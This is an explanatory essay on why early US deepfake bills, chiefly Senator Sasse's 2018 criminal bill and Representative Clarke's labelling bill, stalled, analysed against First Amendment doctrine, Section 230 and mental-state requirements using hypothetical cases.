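# Why early US deepfake bills stalled, and what they show about writing AI law

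## Synthetic media, bills and the legal tests they face

Synthetic media are images, video or audio created or altered by computer so that they can pass as real recordings. A deepfake is synthetic media that appears to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Members of Congress and state legislators have been writing deepfake bills since about 2018, and they have had to account for two older laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish or require speech. Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, generally shields online services from liability for what their users post.

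### The word and the harms

The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user, "deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted sex videos in which he had put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. In December the technology site Motherboard tracked him down and ran the first in-depth article on the practice, as its reporter recounts in VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*. In January 2018 other Reddit users released FakeApp, which made face-swapping much easier. Reddit closed the deepfakes forum the next month. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* names Gal Gadot, Scarlett Johansson and Michelle Obama among the women whose faces the forum's users had used.

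*Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) is the founding legal account of the subject. It broadens the term to cover every kind of highly realistic digital falsification, in sound as well as pictures. The two law professors had published a first version of the argument in February 2018, early enough for the sponsors of the first bills to draw on it. They worried most about a technique that pairs two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. One network produces fakes, the other rates how convincing they are, and the first uses the ratings to improve.

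Fake sexual images had already harmed people. In *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Citron (2019) told the House Intelligence Committee about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who had exposed political corruption. Pseudonymous posters circulated a fake sex video of her with her home address and phone number. For weeks she could barely eat and could not write.

Harm to elections was still mostly hypothetical. Chesney and Citron worried about "decisional chokepoints", short windows in which people make a choice they cannot take back. A fake released the night before a vote can sway voters before anyone refutes it. They saw the same danger in business, where a rival might release a fake of a chief executive during merger talks. They also expected blackmailers to threaten victims with clips they could not disprove. Finally, they described a "liar's dividend", in which growing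 public awareness of deepfakes makes it easier for a guilty person to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

Performers had a different grievance, since an actor may object to being recreated on screen even when nobody in the audience is fooled. Filmmakers had already recreated the dead actor Peter Cushing for *Rogue One* in 2016. Chesney and Citron counted this among the artistic uses of the technology but noted that it upset some people.

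A deepfake victim could already sue for defamation, for intentional infliction of emotional distress or, if someone had used her likeness for commercial gain, under the right of publicity. But the maker might be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages, and a lawsuit draws attention to a deepfake the victim wants people to forget. Chesney and Citron still argued against a flat ban because it would also cover routine editing, art, teaching and parody, and they doubted a court would uphold it. They recommended narrow laws aimed at particular harms.

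### How a bill dies

In Congress, a member introduces a bill and the chamber sends it to a committee. Many bills go no further, because the committee's chair can leave them off the agenda. If the committee takes up a bill, it may hold hearings, rewrite the text and vote to send it to the full chamber. The chamber's leaders must then schedule time for it, and in the Senate a minority can usually hold up a bill that lacks sixty votes. The other chamber must pass the same text, and then the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

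A bill has to complete all these steps within a two-year Congress, or it dies and its sponsor has to start again. Senator Ben Sasse introduced the first federal deepfake bill in December 2018, and according to Axios' *Lawmakers plunge into "deepfake" war* (2019) it expired when the year ended. State bills follow much the same route, often in sessions of a few months, with a governor in place of the president. Committee chairs rarely explain why they don't advance a bill, so it can be hard to tell whether it failed because of a bad definition or a crowded calendar.

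A stalled bill never became law, whether it died in committee or after passing one chamber. Other bills became law only after their sponsors or later legislators narrowed what they covered or whom they made liable. Some laws passed intact but were then blocked, meaning a court stopped the government from enforcing them, wholly or against certain parties. *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, recounts how the influencer Christopher Kohls and the platform X asked courts to block two California election laws. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislatures, finds that lawmakers have had much more success with narrow deepfake bills than with broad AI regulation.

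### What the First Amendment allows

A hypothetical case illustrates the legal tests. Dana makes a video that falsely shows the mayor of her town taking an envelope of cash from a builder. She posts it four days before the mayor stands for re-election, and the state wants to punish her.

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A statute against deceptive videos of candidates is content-based because it covers clips about candidates but not clips about film stars. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most such laws, which means the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Governments rarely meet this standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024). A cap on loudspeaker volume at rallies would get a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, because it applies regardless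 of what anyone says. Under that test, the government needs an important interest and a law not much broader than that interest requires.

Few would deny that a state has a strong interest in honest elections, but in Dana's case it would have difficulty justifying punishment as a way to protect them. If the mayor could answer the clip at a press conference, or if a label would have been enough, a judge may decide that the state had a less restrictive option. The state must also show that an actual problem exists, and a general fear of deepfakes may not be enough.

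**Unprotected categories.** Some speech gets little or no First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the lead opinion of the U.S. Supreme Court listed the main kinds: incitement, obscenity, defamation, fraud, true threats, child pornography, fighting words and speech integral to a crime. Defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, is the one Dana should worry about. A private person can often win a defamation suit by showing that the speaker was careless. A mayor is a public official and must show "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. Dana knew the clip was false because she made it.

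If Dana had used the clip to collect donations for a sham recall campaign, she would have committed fraud, because donors would have lost money by relying on a material lie. If the clip had been sexual, obscenity law might have applied, but its test is hard to meet and nudity alone is not enough.

Even within categories of unprotected speech, a legislature cannot favour some subjects or viewpoints over others. In 1992 the Supreme Court struck down a St. Paul ordinance that punished fighting words only when they insulted people on grounds such as race or religion. A law that banned defamatory deepfakes only when they depicted sitting mayors could invite the same objection.

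**False statements.** *Alvarez* settled that lies as such are not on the list of unprotected speech. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely introduced himself at a public meeting in 2007 as a holder of the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made that claim a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Six of the nine justices found the Act unconstitutional, but they did not agree on why.

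Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, applied strict scrutiny. The government had argued that false statements have no First Amendment value. Kennedy answered that the Court had never treated falsity alone as enough to remove protection, and that such a power would let the government list subjects on which lying was a crime. He saw no proof that Alvarez's lie had lowered the medal's standing, and he saw evidence that ridicule had already countered it.

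Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied intermediate scrutiny because the lie concerned an easily checked fact rather than a matter such as religion or history. Breyer thought Congress could write a better law, such as one that required proof of specific harm or covered only settings where a lie was likely to do damage. He also warned that in politics a lie is more likely to change what people do, but a prosecution is also more likely to turn into censorship, a concern that bears directly on election bills.

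Congress later passed a narrower law, the Stolen Valor Act of 2013. It covers only people who lie with intent to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, as Hudson notes in *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*.

A law against posting any false video of a mayor would be too broad, as the Stolen Valor Act of 2005 was. A law limited to people who knowingly post a fake clip just before polling day to mislead voters would stand a better chance under Breyer's approach. It is much less clear whether that law would survive under Kennedy's. Neither opinion had five votes, so a drafter could not be sure which one a court would follow.

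**Compelled speech.** The state might instead leave the clip up and make Dana label it. The First Amendment also limits laws that make people speak. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising. It applies when businesses must disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their own goods or services. The rule need only be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A commercial disclosure rule that does not qualify for this test may face intermediate or even strict scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech*.

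Dana is not selling anything, so a disclosure rule applied to her would probably fall outside *Zauderer* and face a stricter test. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* objects to labels on nearly all AI-made content for a different reason, which is that legislators have not tied them to a specific problem. A company that sells video-generating software has a weaker case than Dana, because a rule requiring it to disclose facts about its own product looks much more like the one in *Zauderer*.

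**Overbreadth.** A statute covering "any altered video of a public official" would catch Dana, but also a television parody, a re-enactment in a documentary and a news editor who brightened a dark picture. A law is overbroad if it reaches a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may lawfully punish. Dana can raise that defence even if a narrower law could have punished her. Courts allow this because an overbroad law may frighten people like the parodist and the editor into silence. FIRE points to state bills that define "deepfake" so widely that they include content that nobody made with AI, or that shows no identifiable person.

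In 2010 the Supreme Court used the overbreadth doctrine to strike down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty, because the ban could also cover hunting videos. The Court has since made such claims harder to win. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a court must consider everything a law covers and may strike the law down only if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

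A law is **vague** if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against gathering on the pavement in a manner "annoying" to passers-by, because what annoys one person does not annoy another. A ban on videos that "unfairly diminish" a mayor would have the same flaw. Unlike an overbreadth defence, a vagueness defence rarely helps someone whose conduct the law plainly covers. If a statute clearly forbids videos that fake a bribe, someone who makes one cannot complain that other people might be unsure whether it also forbids satire.

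### Section 230

The mayor may never find Dana, and she may have no money if he does, but the platform that carried her clip is easy to find and can pay. However, Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted, and judges have read this broadly. The mayor therefore cannot win a defamation suit against the platform over Dana's clip, even if the platform's staff know it is fake.

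A companion clause protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. It responds to a trial court ruling that held the online company Prodigy liable for users' comments because Prodigy had tried to filter its boards and failed. The sponsors of Section 230 did not want the law to punish companies for trying to remove such material.

According to Chesney and Citron, Section 230's exceptions cover federal criminal law, intellectual property law, a federal communications privacy statute and, since 2018, some sex trafficking claims. State criminal law has no general exception, and a state law making platforms liable for Dana's clip would probably conflict with Section 230. Congress can avoid the problem by making the same conduct a federal crime. Performers may also be able to get around Section 230 if a court treats their claim to their own likeness as intellectual property.

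Chesney and Citron wanted to limit Section 230 immunity to services that take reasonable steps against illegal use. They conceded that companies worried about liability might then remove too much content.

### What the defendant knew

A drafter also has to choose a mental state, meaning what a defendant must have known or intended to be liable. Take Lee, a neighbour who shares Dana's clip. From the easiest case for a prosecutor to the hardest:

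- Strict liability: Lee is liable even though he had every reason to think the clip was real.
- Negligence: Lee is liable because a reasonable person would have checked first.
- Recklessness: Lee suspected that the clip was fake and shared it anyway.
- Knowledge: Lee knew that the clip was fake.
- Specific intent: Lee knew that it was fake and shared it in order to make the mayor lose.

The ABA Journal read the Stolen Valor Act of 2005 as imposing strict liability, so that a veteran who confused his Purple Heart with a Medal of Honor would have broken the law. Justice Breyer read the Act as requiring knowledge that the statement was false, because such requirements protect speakers who make honest mistakes. They also require prosecutors to prove what the speaker knew.

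### The eight cases

- December 2018: a Senate bill to make malicious deepfakes a federal crime.
- June 2019: a House bill to make the creators of deepfakes label their work.
- From 2018: bills on digital replicas of performers, first in New York and later in Congress.
- From 2019: state and then federal laws against fake sexual images.
- 2019: the first election deepfake laws, in Texas and California, and the federal bills that did not pass.
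- From 2024: court challenges to election deepfake laws.
- 2024: California bills on watermarks for AI-made content.
- From 2025: Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images.

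## The 2018 Senate bill to make malicious deepfakes a crime

On 21 December 2018, Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, introduced S. 3805, the *Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018* (U.S. Senate, 2018). The four-page bill would have added one section to the federal criminal code, titled "Fraud in connection with audiovisual records". Sasse tied the new crime to whatever other laws already prohibited instead of listing the harmful uses of deepfakes he wanted to punish, and most criticism of the bill stems from that choice.

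### The text, clause by clause

The bill defined a deepfake as any electronic image, video or sound recording that would "falsely appear to a reasonable observer to be an authentic record" of what a person had said or done. The definition named no technology, so it would cover both a face swap made by a neural network and a recorded speech that someone had cut up and rejoined by hand. It would leave out a cartoon or a crude paste-up, because no reasonable observer would take either for a real recording. Consent made no difference, so a digital double that an actor had approved would still count.

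The bill would have created two offences. The first was making a deepfake with the intent to distribute it and the intent that distributing it would "facilitate criminal or tortious conduct" under federal, state, local or tribal law. A tort is a civil wrong, such as defamation or trespass, for which the victim can sue. The second offence was distributing a deepfake with "actual knowledge" that it was one and the same intent to facilitate such conduct. Someone who only suspected that a clip was fake and shared it anyway would not have committed either offence.

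The maximum penalty was ordinarily two years in prison, but it rose to ten if the deepfake "could be reasonably expected" to facilitate violence or to affect a government proceeding. The second category covered elections and foreign relations, as well as any administrative proceeding of a local agency. To get the longer term, a prosecutor would have had to show only that the effect was foreseeable, not that the defendant intended it.

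Under the bill, an online service would not be liable for restricting access to deepfakes in good faith, or for giving others the tools to do so.

**Protected speech.** Nobody would be liable for "any activity protected by the First Amendment".

### A restaurant owner and a licensing hearing

Suppose Omar, who runs a café, fakes a video of Rosa, who owns the restaurant across the road, scraping mould off a steak and serving it. He posts the clip on a neighbourhood forum. This is defamation under state law, so Rosa can sue him for damages.

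Under S. 3805, Omar would also have committed a federal felony, because he made and posted a deepfake to defame Rosa. If her liquor licence were up for renewal before a city board, a prosecutor could argue that anyone would expect the clip to affect the hearing. Omar would then face up to ten years in prison, even if he had not been thinking about the board when he posted it. The First Amendment clause would probably not protect him, since he knew the clip was false. The bill would not have applied if he had told the same lie in a written review.

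Under the bill, a fake sex video would usually have carried a maximum of two years in prison. The ten-year maximum might have applied in a case like Rana Ayyub's, because publishing a victim's home address makes violence easier to foresee. But nothing in the bill treated sexual humiliation as serious in itself. The law professor Rebecca Delfino concluded in *Pornographic Deepfakes* (2019) that the bill's drafters had political deepfakes in mind, not the women who were already being harmed.

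The restaurant example may not fully hold. Omar's posting of the clip is itself the defamation, so it is a little odd to say that it "facilitates" defamation. A court might have required the clip to help with a separate wrong, such as fraud or a campaign of harassment. Delfino took the broader view that intending to violate some other criminal or tort law was enough. The bill did not settle the point, which is a serious gap in a criminal statute.

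### Crimes that borrow from other laws

Orin Kerr, a law professor, made the best-known case against the bill in January 2019, in *Should Congress Pass A "Deep Fakes" Law?* on The Volokh Conspiracy. He began by noting that crimes committed with deepfakes are already illegal. Federal law also punishes people who help others commit crimes, and the states have similar rules. Someone who uses a deepfake to empty a victim's bank account has committed fraud with or without S. 3805, so for conduct like this the bill mostly added a second charge.

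The bill added much more for torts, since it turned a private dispute into a possible prison sentence. Kerr objected that an enormous amount of ordinary behaviour is at least arguably tortious. He imagined a woman, Sally, who puts her own face on a clip of President Trump at a rally and hands out copies at a party. The band is so loud that the party is a nuisance to the neighbours, which is a tort. People came for the copies, so Sally has arguably distributed a deepfake to facilitate a tort.

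The example is strained, and Kerr said only that Sally might be guilty. Her clip may not even meet the definition, since a reasonable observer knows that Sally is not the president. But the bill did not require the tort to involve deception, and it did not specify whether Sally had to know that her party was tortious. Kerr also asked about a man who throws an old phone at his neighbour, knowing that a deepfake is stored on it. The man has arguably distributed the file, and he has certainly facilitated violence.

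Kerr's stronger evidence came from real prosecutions. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, makes unauthorized access to a computer a felony if the person did it to further any crime or tort. In the Lori Drew case, prosecutors charged a woman with breaking MySpace's terms of service to inflict emotional distress, a state-law tort. In *United States v. Auernheimer*, they charged unauthorized access under federal law in furtherance of unauthorized access under state law. In *United States v. Cioni*, the crime allegedly furthered was another federal unauthorized-access offence. Although charges do not always lead to convictions, these cases show that prosecutors use such clauses in ways that their drafters probably did not expect.

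The same clause could also make the bill too narrow. Delfino pointed out that a prosecutor would have to prove an intent to violate some other law, and in 2019 other laws often did not protect victims of fake sexual images. Many state "revenge porn" statutes required that the victim had expected the image to stay private, which nobody expects of an image that someone else invented. A man who posted a fake sex video of a colleague to amuse his friends could argue that he had not intended any crime or tort. Delfino wanted Congress to make posting fake sexual images a crime in itself, as it later did.

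### Platforms and protected speech

Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges, so platforms could in principle have been prosecuted under the bill. Axios read the bill as covering platforms that knew they were distributing a deepfake, and suggested they could respond with a reporting system like those for pirated films. Danielle Citron told Axios that the bill put too much liability on distributors and could scare platforms into removing everything users reported. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who led the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, worried instead that it could be nearly impossible to prove that a platform had actual knowledge.

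The bill's text supports Franks more than Citron. A platform that knew about a deepfake would have been guilty only if it also intended the distribution to facilitate a crime or tort, and a company that is slow to answer complaints rarely intends that. Citron could still have been right about how companies would behave, because their lawyers might have preferred deleting a clip to arguing about intent.

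The clause protecting platforms would have done little to change this. Nothing else in the bill made it a crime to remove a deepfake, so the clause had little to excuse. Its main use was probably to stop prosecutors from treating a platform's screening as evidence against it, much as the court in the Prodigy case had held Prodigy's filtering against the company.

The First Amendment clause had even less effect. The Constitution overrides federal statutes, so a court would have had to protect the same speakers without the clause. Delfino thought it would allow a parody or satire defence for nearly every deepfake. Defendants could have raised that defence, but they would have won only where the First Amendment already protected them.

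The clause in S. 3805 did not help speakers work out whether their speech was protected. A comedian with a realistic clip of a senator taking a bribe would have needed to know whether viewers would understand the joke, and whether a court would agree. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in the same Axios article that a federal crime might hamper parody videos. A list of exempt uses, like the one in the House labelling bill of June 2019, would have given the comedian something to rely on. At most, the Senate bill's clause might have encouraged a judge to read the offences narrowly.

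### The case for the bill

Sasse's bill avoided several easy mistakes. It did not punish people who were fooled by a deepfake and passed it on, put duties on companies that make editing software, or require artists or film studios to label anything. The definition was broad enough to include computer-generated imagery in films, as Delfino objected, but film-makers would have broken the law only if they also intended to facilitate a crime or tort. They were at risk mainly where the film itself might be tortious, for instance because it used an actor's likeness without permission.

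The definition would also have still worked as the technology changed, because it depended on whether a recording looked authentic, not on how someone made it. A statute that referred to the neural networks of 2018 might have missed later methods.

S. 3805 also had a constitutional argument in its favour. It went part of the way towards the narrower kind of law that Justice Breyer had suggested in *Alvarez*, because it tied the lie to another legal wrong, but it did not require proof that anyone had been harmed.

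Finally, a federal criminal law can reach deepfake makers whom a lawsuit cannot because they are anonymous or have no money. Delfino argued that federal prosecutors and the FBI have the resources to find them across state lines. She proposed a narrower crime, limited to sexual deepfakes, but her point also applies to Sasse's bill. It answers part of Kerr's objection, because a second law against the same conduct can be useful if nobody can enforce the first, but it does not explain why the second law had to cover every tort.

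### Timing and drafting

Sasse introduced the bill the day before a government shutdown, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the same day. The official record on GovInfo (2018) lists no further action and no sponsor except Sasse. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended thirteen days later, on 3 January 2019.

Congress can move that fast when nobody objects, but it was unlikely to do so for a new federal crime with one sponsor. Even a perfectly drafted bill would almost certainly have died. We can't infer much from the lack of cosponsors, since Sasse had hardly any time to find them. Kerr's and Delfino's criticisms came after the bill had expired, so they cannot have caused its failure.

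The bill's drafting may have mattered more to whether Sasse reintroduced it. His office told Axios in January 2019 that he intended to, but there is no sign that he did. That July, Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes* (2019) called the bill "short-lived" and described two others in Congress. Legal and technical experts told Axios that the early federal and state bills were too broad, too vague or too weak. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, thought their sponsors had written them too quickly. Such criticism may have put Sasse off, or he may have turned to other things.

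The Senate did act on deepfakes in the new Congress, passing a bipartisan bill in October 2019 that would have required the Department of Homeland Security to report on the technology. LegiScan's *US SB2065* (2019) records that it then died in a House committee. The bill was easier to support because it did not make anyone liable.

Massachusetts gives a rough idea of how Sasse's wording might have done with more time. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.3366* (2019) copied his definition, his two offences and his First Amendment clause almost word for word. It dropped the ten-year term and set a maximum of two and a half years. It did not become law, and Representative Jay Livingstone filed a bill with the same offences in 2021. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to protect against deep fakes* (2021), a committee scheduled a hearing for that July. In June 2022 the House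 added the bill to a study order, a common way to set a bill aside.

So a bill with this wording failed in a legislature that had more than a year to consider it. This is only weak evidence that the wording was the reason, because the committee may have had other priorities, and a state law would have lacked the advantages of a federal one. Livingstone did change his approach, though. His 2023 bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to protect against deep fakes* (2023), kept the old title, but its petition asked for a task force on deepfakes and digital provenance.

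## The House bill that required deepfake makers to label their work

Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, took a different approach from Sasse. Her bill would have let people make deepfakes as long as they labeled them as deepfakes. She introduced it on 12 June 2019 as H.R. 3230, the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act. DEEP FAKES stands for a phrase that begins "Defending Each and Every Person from False Appearances". Clarke said she wanted to combat disinformation in US elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bill won't stop meddling in 2020 elections, say technology experts*. She introduced new versions in 2021 (H.R. 2395) and 2023 (H.R. 5586), but none of the three versions got out of committee.

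### Three definitions, one inside another

The 2019 bill already had the main parts of the later bills. BillTrack50's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019) lists a watermark, visible or audible notices, a private right of action and a duty on software makers. The later bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Defending Each and Every Person from False Appearances* (2021), details the scheme, which depends on three nested terms.

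The bill's widest term, "deep fake", covered any video, sound recording, electronic image or photograph that seemed to show a person saying or doing something they had not. The definition did not mention AI, but it required the maker to have relied substantially on "technical means" rather than on someone's skill as an impersonator.

"Material activity" was meant to limit the bill to harmful content. It covered falsified speech or conduct that caused perceptible harm to a person or to society, or that a reasonable person would recognise as tending to cause it. But the list of harms included "misrepresentation" and "the alteration of a public policy debate or election". The harm requirement therefore excluded very little, because every convincing deepfake misrepresents somebody and any effective political satire alters a debate at least slightly.

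The labelling duty applied to an "advanced technological false personation record". A deepfake of a living person qualified if it met two conditions:

- A reasonable person, considering its quality and the channel where it appeared, would believe that it accurately showed material activity.
- The person shown had not consented.

A deepfake of a dead person qualified only if it was also likely to further a crime or interfere improperly in an official proceeding, a policy debate or an election. The consent condition improved on Sasse's definition by excluding digital doubles that actors had approved.

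The word "advanced" had no legal effect, because a separate clause said it "shall not be interpreted as narrowing the definition". Most readers would still expect the word to exclude simple edits. Clarke had a sensible reason to cover those edits, since a fraudster should not escape by arguing that his software was primitive, but she could have covered them by leaving the word out.

### The Pelosi video

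In May 2019, before Clarke introduced her bill, a video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi spread across social media after a simple edit slowed it down so that she seemed to slur her words. The video had more than 3 million views, according to an Associated Press story in The Recorder. YouTube deleted it, while Facebook labelled it as false and slowed its spread.

The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes the day after Clarke introduced the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) complained afterwards that lawmakers had used the word for all sorts of altered media, including the Pelosi video, *Forrest Gump* and Milli Vanilli's lip-syncing. The hearing transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), only partly supports the complaint. Adam Schiff, the chairman, said the Pelosi video was a crude manual edit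 that some people called a "cheapfake". Brad Wenstrup praised *Forrest Gump* as entertainment, and Rick Crawford mentioned Milli Vanilli as a joke.

The members used the Pelosi video as a stand-in for deepfakes when they discussed what platforms should do. Schiff asked Danielle Citron whether a platform had been right to leave it up with a label. She said platforms should remove such impersonations once they identify them. Jim Himes called her answer one of the scarier things he had heard that morning. He wanted a rule that distinguished a Russian operation from satire in Mad magazine, and he worried about the long tradition of mocking politicians "who richly deserve being satirized". Nobody mentioned Clarke's bill, although two of its sponsors, André Carson and Raja Krishnamoorthi, sat on the committee.

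Clarke's definition probably covered the Pelosi video, the most famous altered video of 2019. Pelosi had spoken the words without slurring them, the effect depended on editing software, and many viewers believed it. However, the bill exempted recordings of real people from the notices if nobody had "substantially digitally modified" them. A court would have had to decide whether changing the speed of a clip was a substantial modification.

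### Labelling a six-minute clip

The 2021 version of the bill required a video with sound to include at least one spoken statement that someone had altered it, and to show written text at the bottom of the picture throughout. Both had to briefly describe the extent of the alteration. A silent video or a photograph needed the written text but no spoken statement. Anything with moving pictures also had to contain an embedded digital watermark.

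Suppose Priya, a comedian, uses voice-cloning software to make a six-minute recording of a senator mocking his donors. The bill would have required her to include a spoken statement and description at the beginning. Because the recording is longer than two minutes, she would also have had to include at least one more of each during every two-minute period "thereafter".

The natural reading is that "thereafter" means after the first two minutes. Priya would then need three notices:

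- one at the very start
- one between minutes two and four
- one between minutes four and six.

A stricter reader might start counting right after the opening notice, which would add one in the first two minutes, for a total of four. Each notice might run, "The senator's voice in this recording is artificial, and he said none of these words." If that takes ten seconds, three notices would fill half a minute, or about 8% of the clip, and interrupt the joke twice.

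The rules had some odd effects. If Priya posted the recording with a still photograph of the senator, it would become an audiovisual record. She would need only one spoken notice and written text throughout, with no watermark because the picture didn't move. If she imitated the senator's voice herself, without software, she would need no notice, even if she fooled many people.

Priya might not need a label for the cloned voice either. On her comedy podcast, a reasonable listener would know that the senator was not really speaking, so the clip would fall outside the definition. But the definition also depended on where the clip appeared. If a fan cut the introduction and posted the rest on a political forum, listeners there might well believe it. The bill did not make clear whether Priya, who had made the clip for a different audience, would then have broken the law.

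### Penalties and lawsuits

A maker who left out a required notice or watermark could face a civil penalty of up to $150,000 per record. The government would have had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the record online or knew that someone would, but not that the maker meant to deceive anyone.

Prison was possible only for a knowing violation, with a maximum of five years, and only in one of four situations:

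- The record showed the person nude or in sexual acts, and the maker intended to humiliate or otherwise harass them.
- The maker intended to cause violence or armed or diplomatic conflict, or to interfere in an official proceeding such as an election, and the record posed a credible threat of doing so.
- The maker was committing fraud, false personation or identity theft.
- The maker was a foreign power or its agent and was trying to influence a policy debate or an election.

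The same penalties applied to people who removed or hid someone else's notices in order to distribute the result.

This criminal provision was much narrower than Sasse's, which drew on all of tort law. Lipkowitz (2020), in *Manipulated Reality, Menaced Democracy*, preferred Sasse's approach because future deepfakes might cause harms not on Clarke's list. But adopting it would have brought back Orin Kerr's objection that much ordinary behaviour is arguably tortious.

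The person depicted could also sue. A court would award the largest of several sums: actual losses plus the maker's profits, $50,000 for harm or a tangible risk of it, $100,000 if the record showed outrageous conduct, or $150,000 for an explicit sexual deepfake intended to humiliate or harass. If Priya's clip lacked required notices and put the senator at tangible risk of harm, he could claim at least $50,000 even if he had lost no money.

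Clarke's bill would have allowed a suit against the record itself, called a suit *in rem*, when its maker was abroad or anonymous. The court could have declared that the record was probably false and unlabelled, and ordered the maker to give up any profits. A victim could have shown the declaration to an employer or a platform, though it would not have removed the video from the internet. The 2021 version would have waived the filing fee for people who swore that their main purpose was to restore their reputation.

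### Exceptions and permission from the Attorney General

The bill did not require the spoken and written notices on unfinished work, some re-edits of older films and music, or records that had their own more prominent disclosure. It also excused parodies, re-enactments and fiction that a reasonable person would not mistake for reality. Federal employees acting for public safety or national security were exempt too, which EFF called creepy.

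All these exceptions applied only to the notices. An undercover federal officer could have posted a fake video without a caption, but the file would still have needed an embedded watermark identifying it as altered. Only the Attorney General could lift that requirement, by regulation, for a whole class of records. The government exemption as written was therefore narrower than EFF suggested, but an Attorney General who wanted to help federal investigators could have widened it easily.

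A maker who was unsure about the law could ask the Attorney General for an advisory opinion. The Attorney General had to answer within 30 days and could not take action against anyone who relied on the answer in good faith. This process might have suited a film studio, but a comedian joking about that week's news could not wait a month. The protection also did not apply to lawsuits by the person depicted, so the senator could still have sued Priya even if she had followed the Attorney General's advice.

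The bill would also have let the Attorney General waive the requirements for other categories of record if a producer showed that complying would impede lawful activity protected by the First Amendment. A satirist who wanted to publish an unlabeled deepfake mocking a politician would have had to ask a member of the president's cabinet for permission. Clarke probably meant the waiver to protect speech, but it would also have given the government a say in which satire needed a label.

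### The objections

**Dishonest people would not comply.** EFF predicted that trolls would ignore the labelling rules, especially outside the United States. Lipkowitz, who broadly supported the bill, agreed that it was unlikely to stop harmful deepfakes, because watermarks are easy to remove and makers are hard to trace. Citron thought creators should label their work, as sponsors of political advertisements do, but when Denny Heck questioned her at the hearing, she had conceded that the United States could not enforce such a rule against foreign creators.

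Clarke's bill tried to deal with this by claiming jurisdiction abroad whenever the maker or the person depicted was a US citizen or permanent resident, and by allowing lawsuits against the deepfake itself. If a company reasonably believed people would use its software to make deepfakes, the software also had to have the "technical capability" to insert watermarks and notices, and users had to acknowledge their legal obligations.

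The software duty only required a program to offer a label, which any user, including a malicious one, could leave off. The duty was very broad because it relied on the widest definition, "deep fake", which did not require harm or lack of consent, so a company selling ordinary video-editing or film-effects software might have had to add the feature.

Lipkowitz made a better argument for the bill, saying it would make clear to honest makers what the law required and let victims sue in the rare cases where they could identify the culprit. These benefits are real but modest for a rule that would also have covered many people who meant no harm.

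**A label does not undo the harm.** Citron told Axios in July 2019 that people believe deepfake sex videos and "won't see the watermark". The text of Clarke's bill supports this objection more strongly than it supports EFF's complaint about trolls. If a man had posted a fake sex video of a colleague with every required notice, he would have complied with the bill, and she could not have sued him under it. The bill said that labelling a deepfake would not make it lawful if another law prohibited it, but few laws prohibited deepfakes in 2019.

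At the hearing, Citron called labels "incredibly important" and said they were sometimes the ideal remedy, but not for a defamatory deepfake that people would believe despite the label.

Mary Anne Franks told Axios that proposals about political deepfakes would not protect the women who were most at risk. Her criticism applies only partly to Clarke's bill, which reserved its highest statutory damages for sexual deepfakes and would have put a coordinator for victims in every US Attorney's office. But the bill would have punished people for omitting the label rather than for making the image. By then, Franks and Citron were helping a House member, whom they would not name, draft a bill on digital impersonation in general.

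EFF objected that the bill made it a crime to leave out a label with intent to "humiliate" someone but did not define the word. Lipkowitz also thought that "humiliate" and "diplomatic conflict" might be too vague. Under the 2021 text, however, intent to humiliate mattered for criminal liability only if the deepfake showed the victim nude or in sexual acts. A comedian who humiliated a senator with a deepfake that showed neither would not have committed this offence. A jury would have little trouble deciding whether someone who faked a nude or sexual video meant to humiliate the person in it.

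EFF had a stronger argument when it said that the criminal provisions did not require proof of harm. The provision on violence and elections required a credible threat, but the one on sexual images did not require prosecutors to show that the victim had been harmed. The vaguest wording was in the definition of material activity, which also applied to the civil penalties.

EFF pointed out that the bill did not say who had to prove that something was a parody, and warned that the uncertainty could frighten creators. The definition partly settled this, because a record counted only if a reasonable person would believe it, and the government or the person suing would normally have to prove that. But the parody exception repeated almost the same test, and courts often expect defendants to show that an exception applies. Clarke could have solved the problem by deleting the exception or adding a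 sentence about the burden of proof.

Neither change would have helped a parody that briefly fools people. EFF argued that such confusion is part of how parody works. Its example was a video by two artists and the Israeli company Canny AI, in which Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appears to boast about controlling stolen data. Even Citron, who wanted the Pelosi video taken down, thought Facebook was right to leave this one up.

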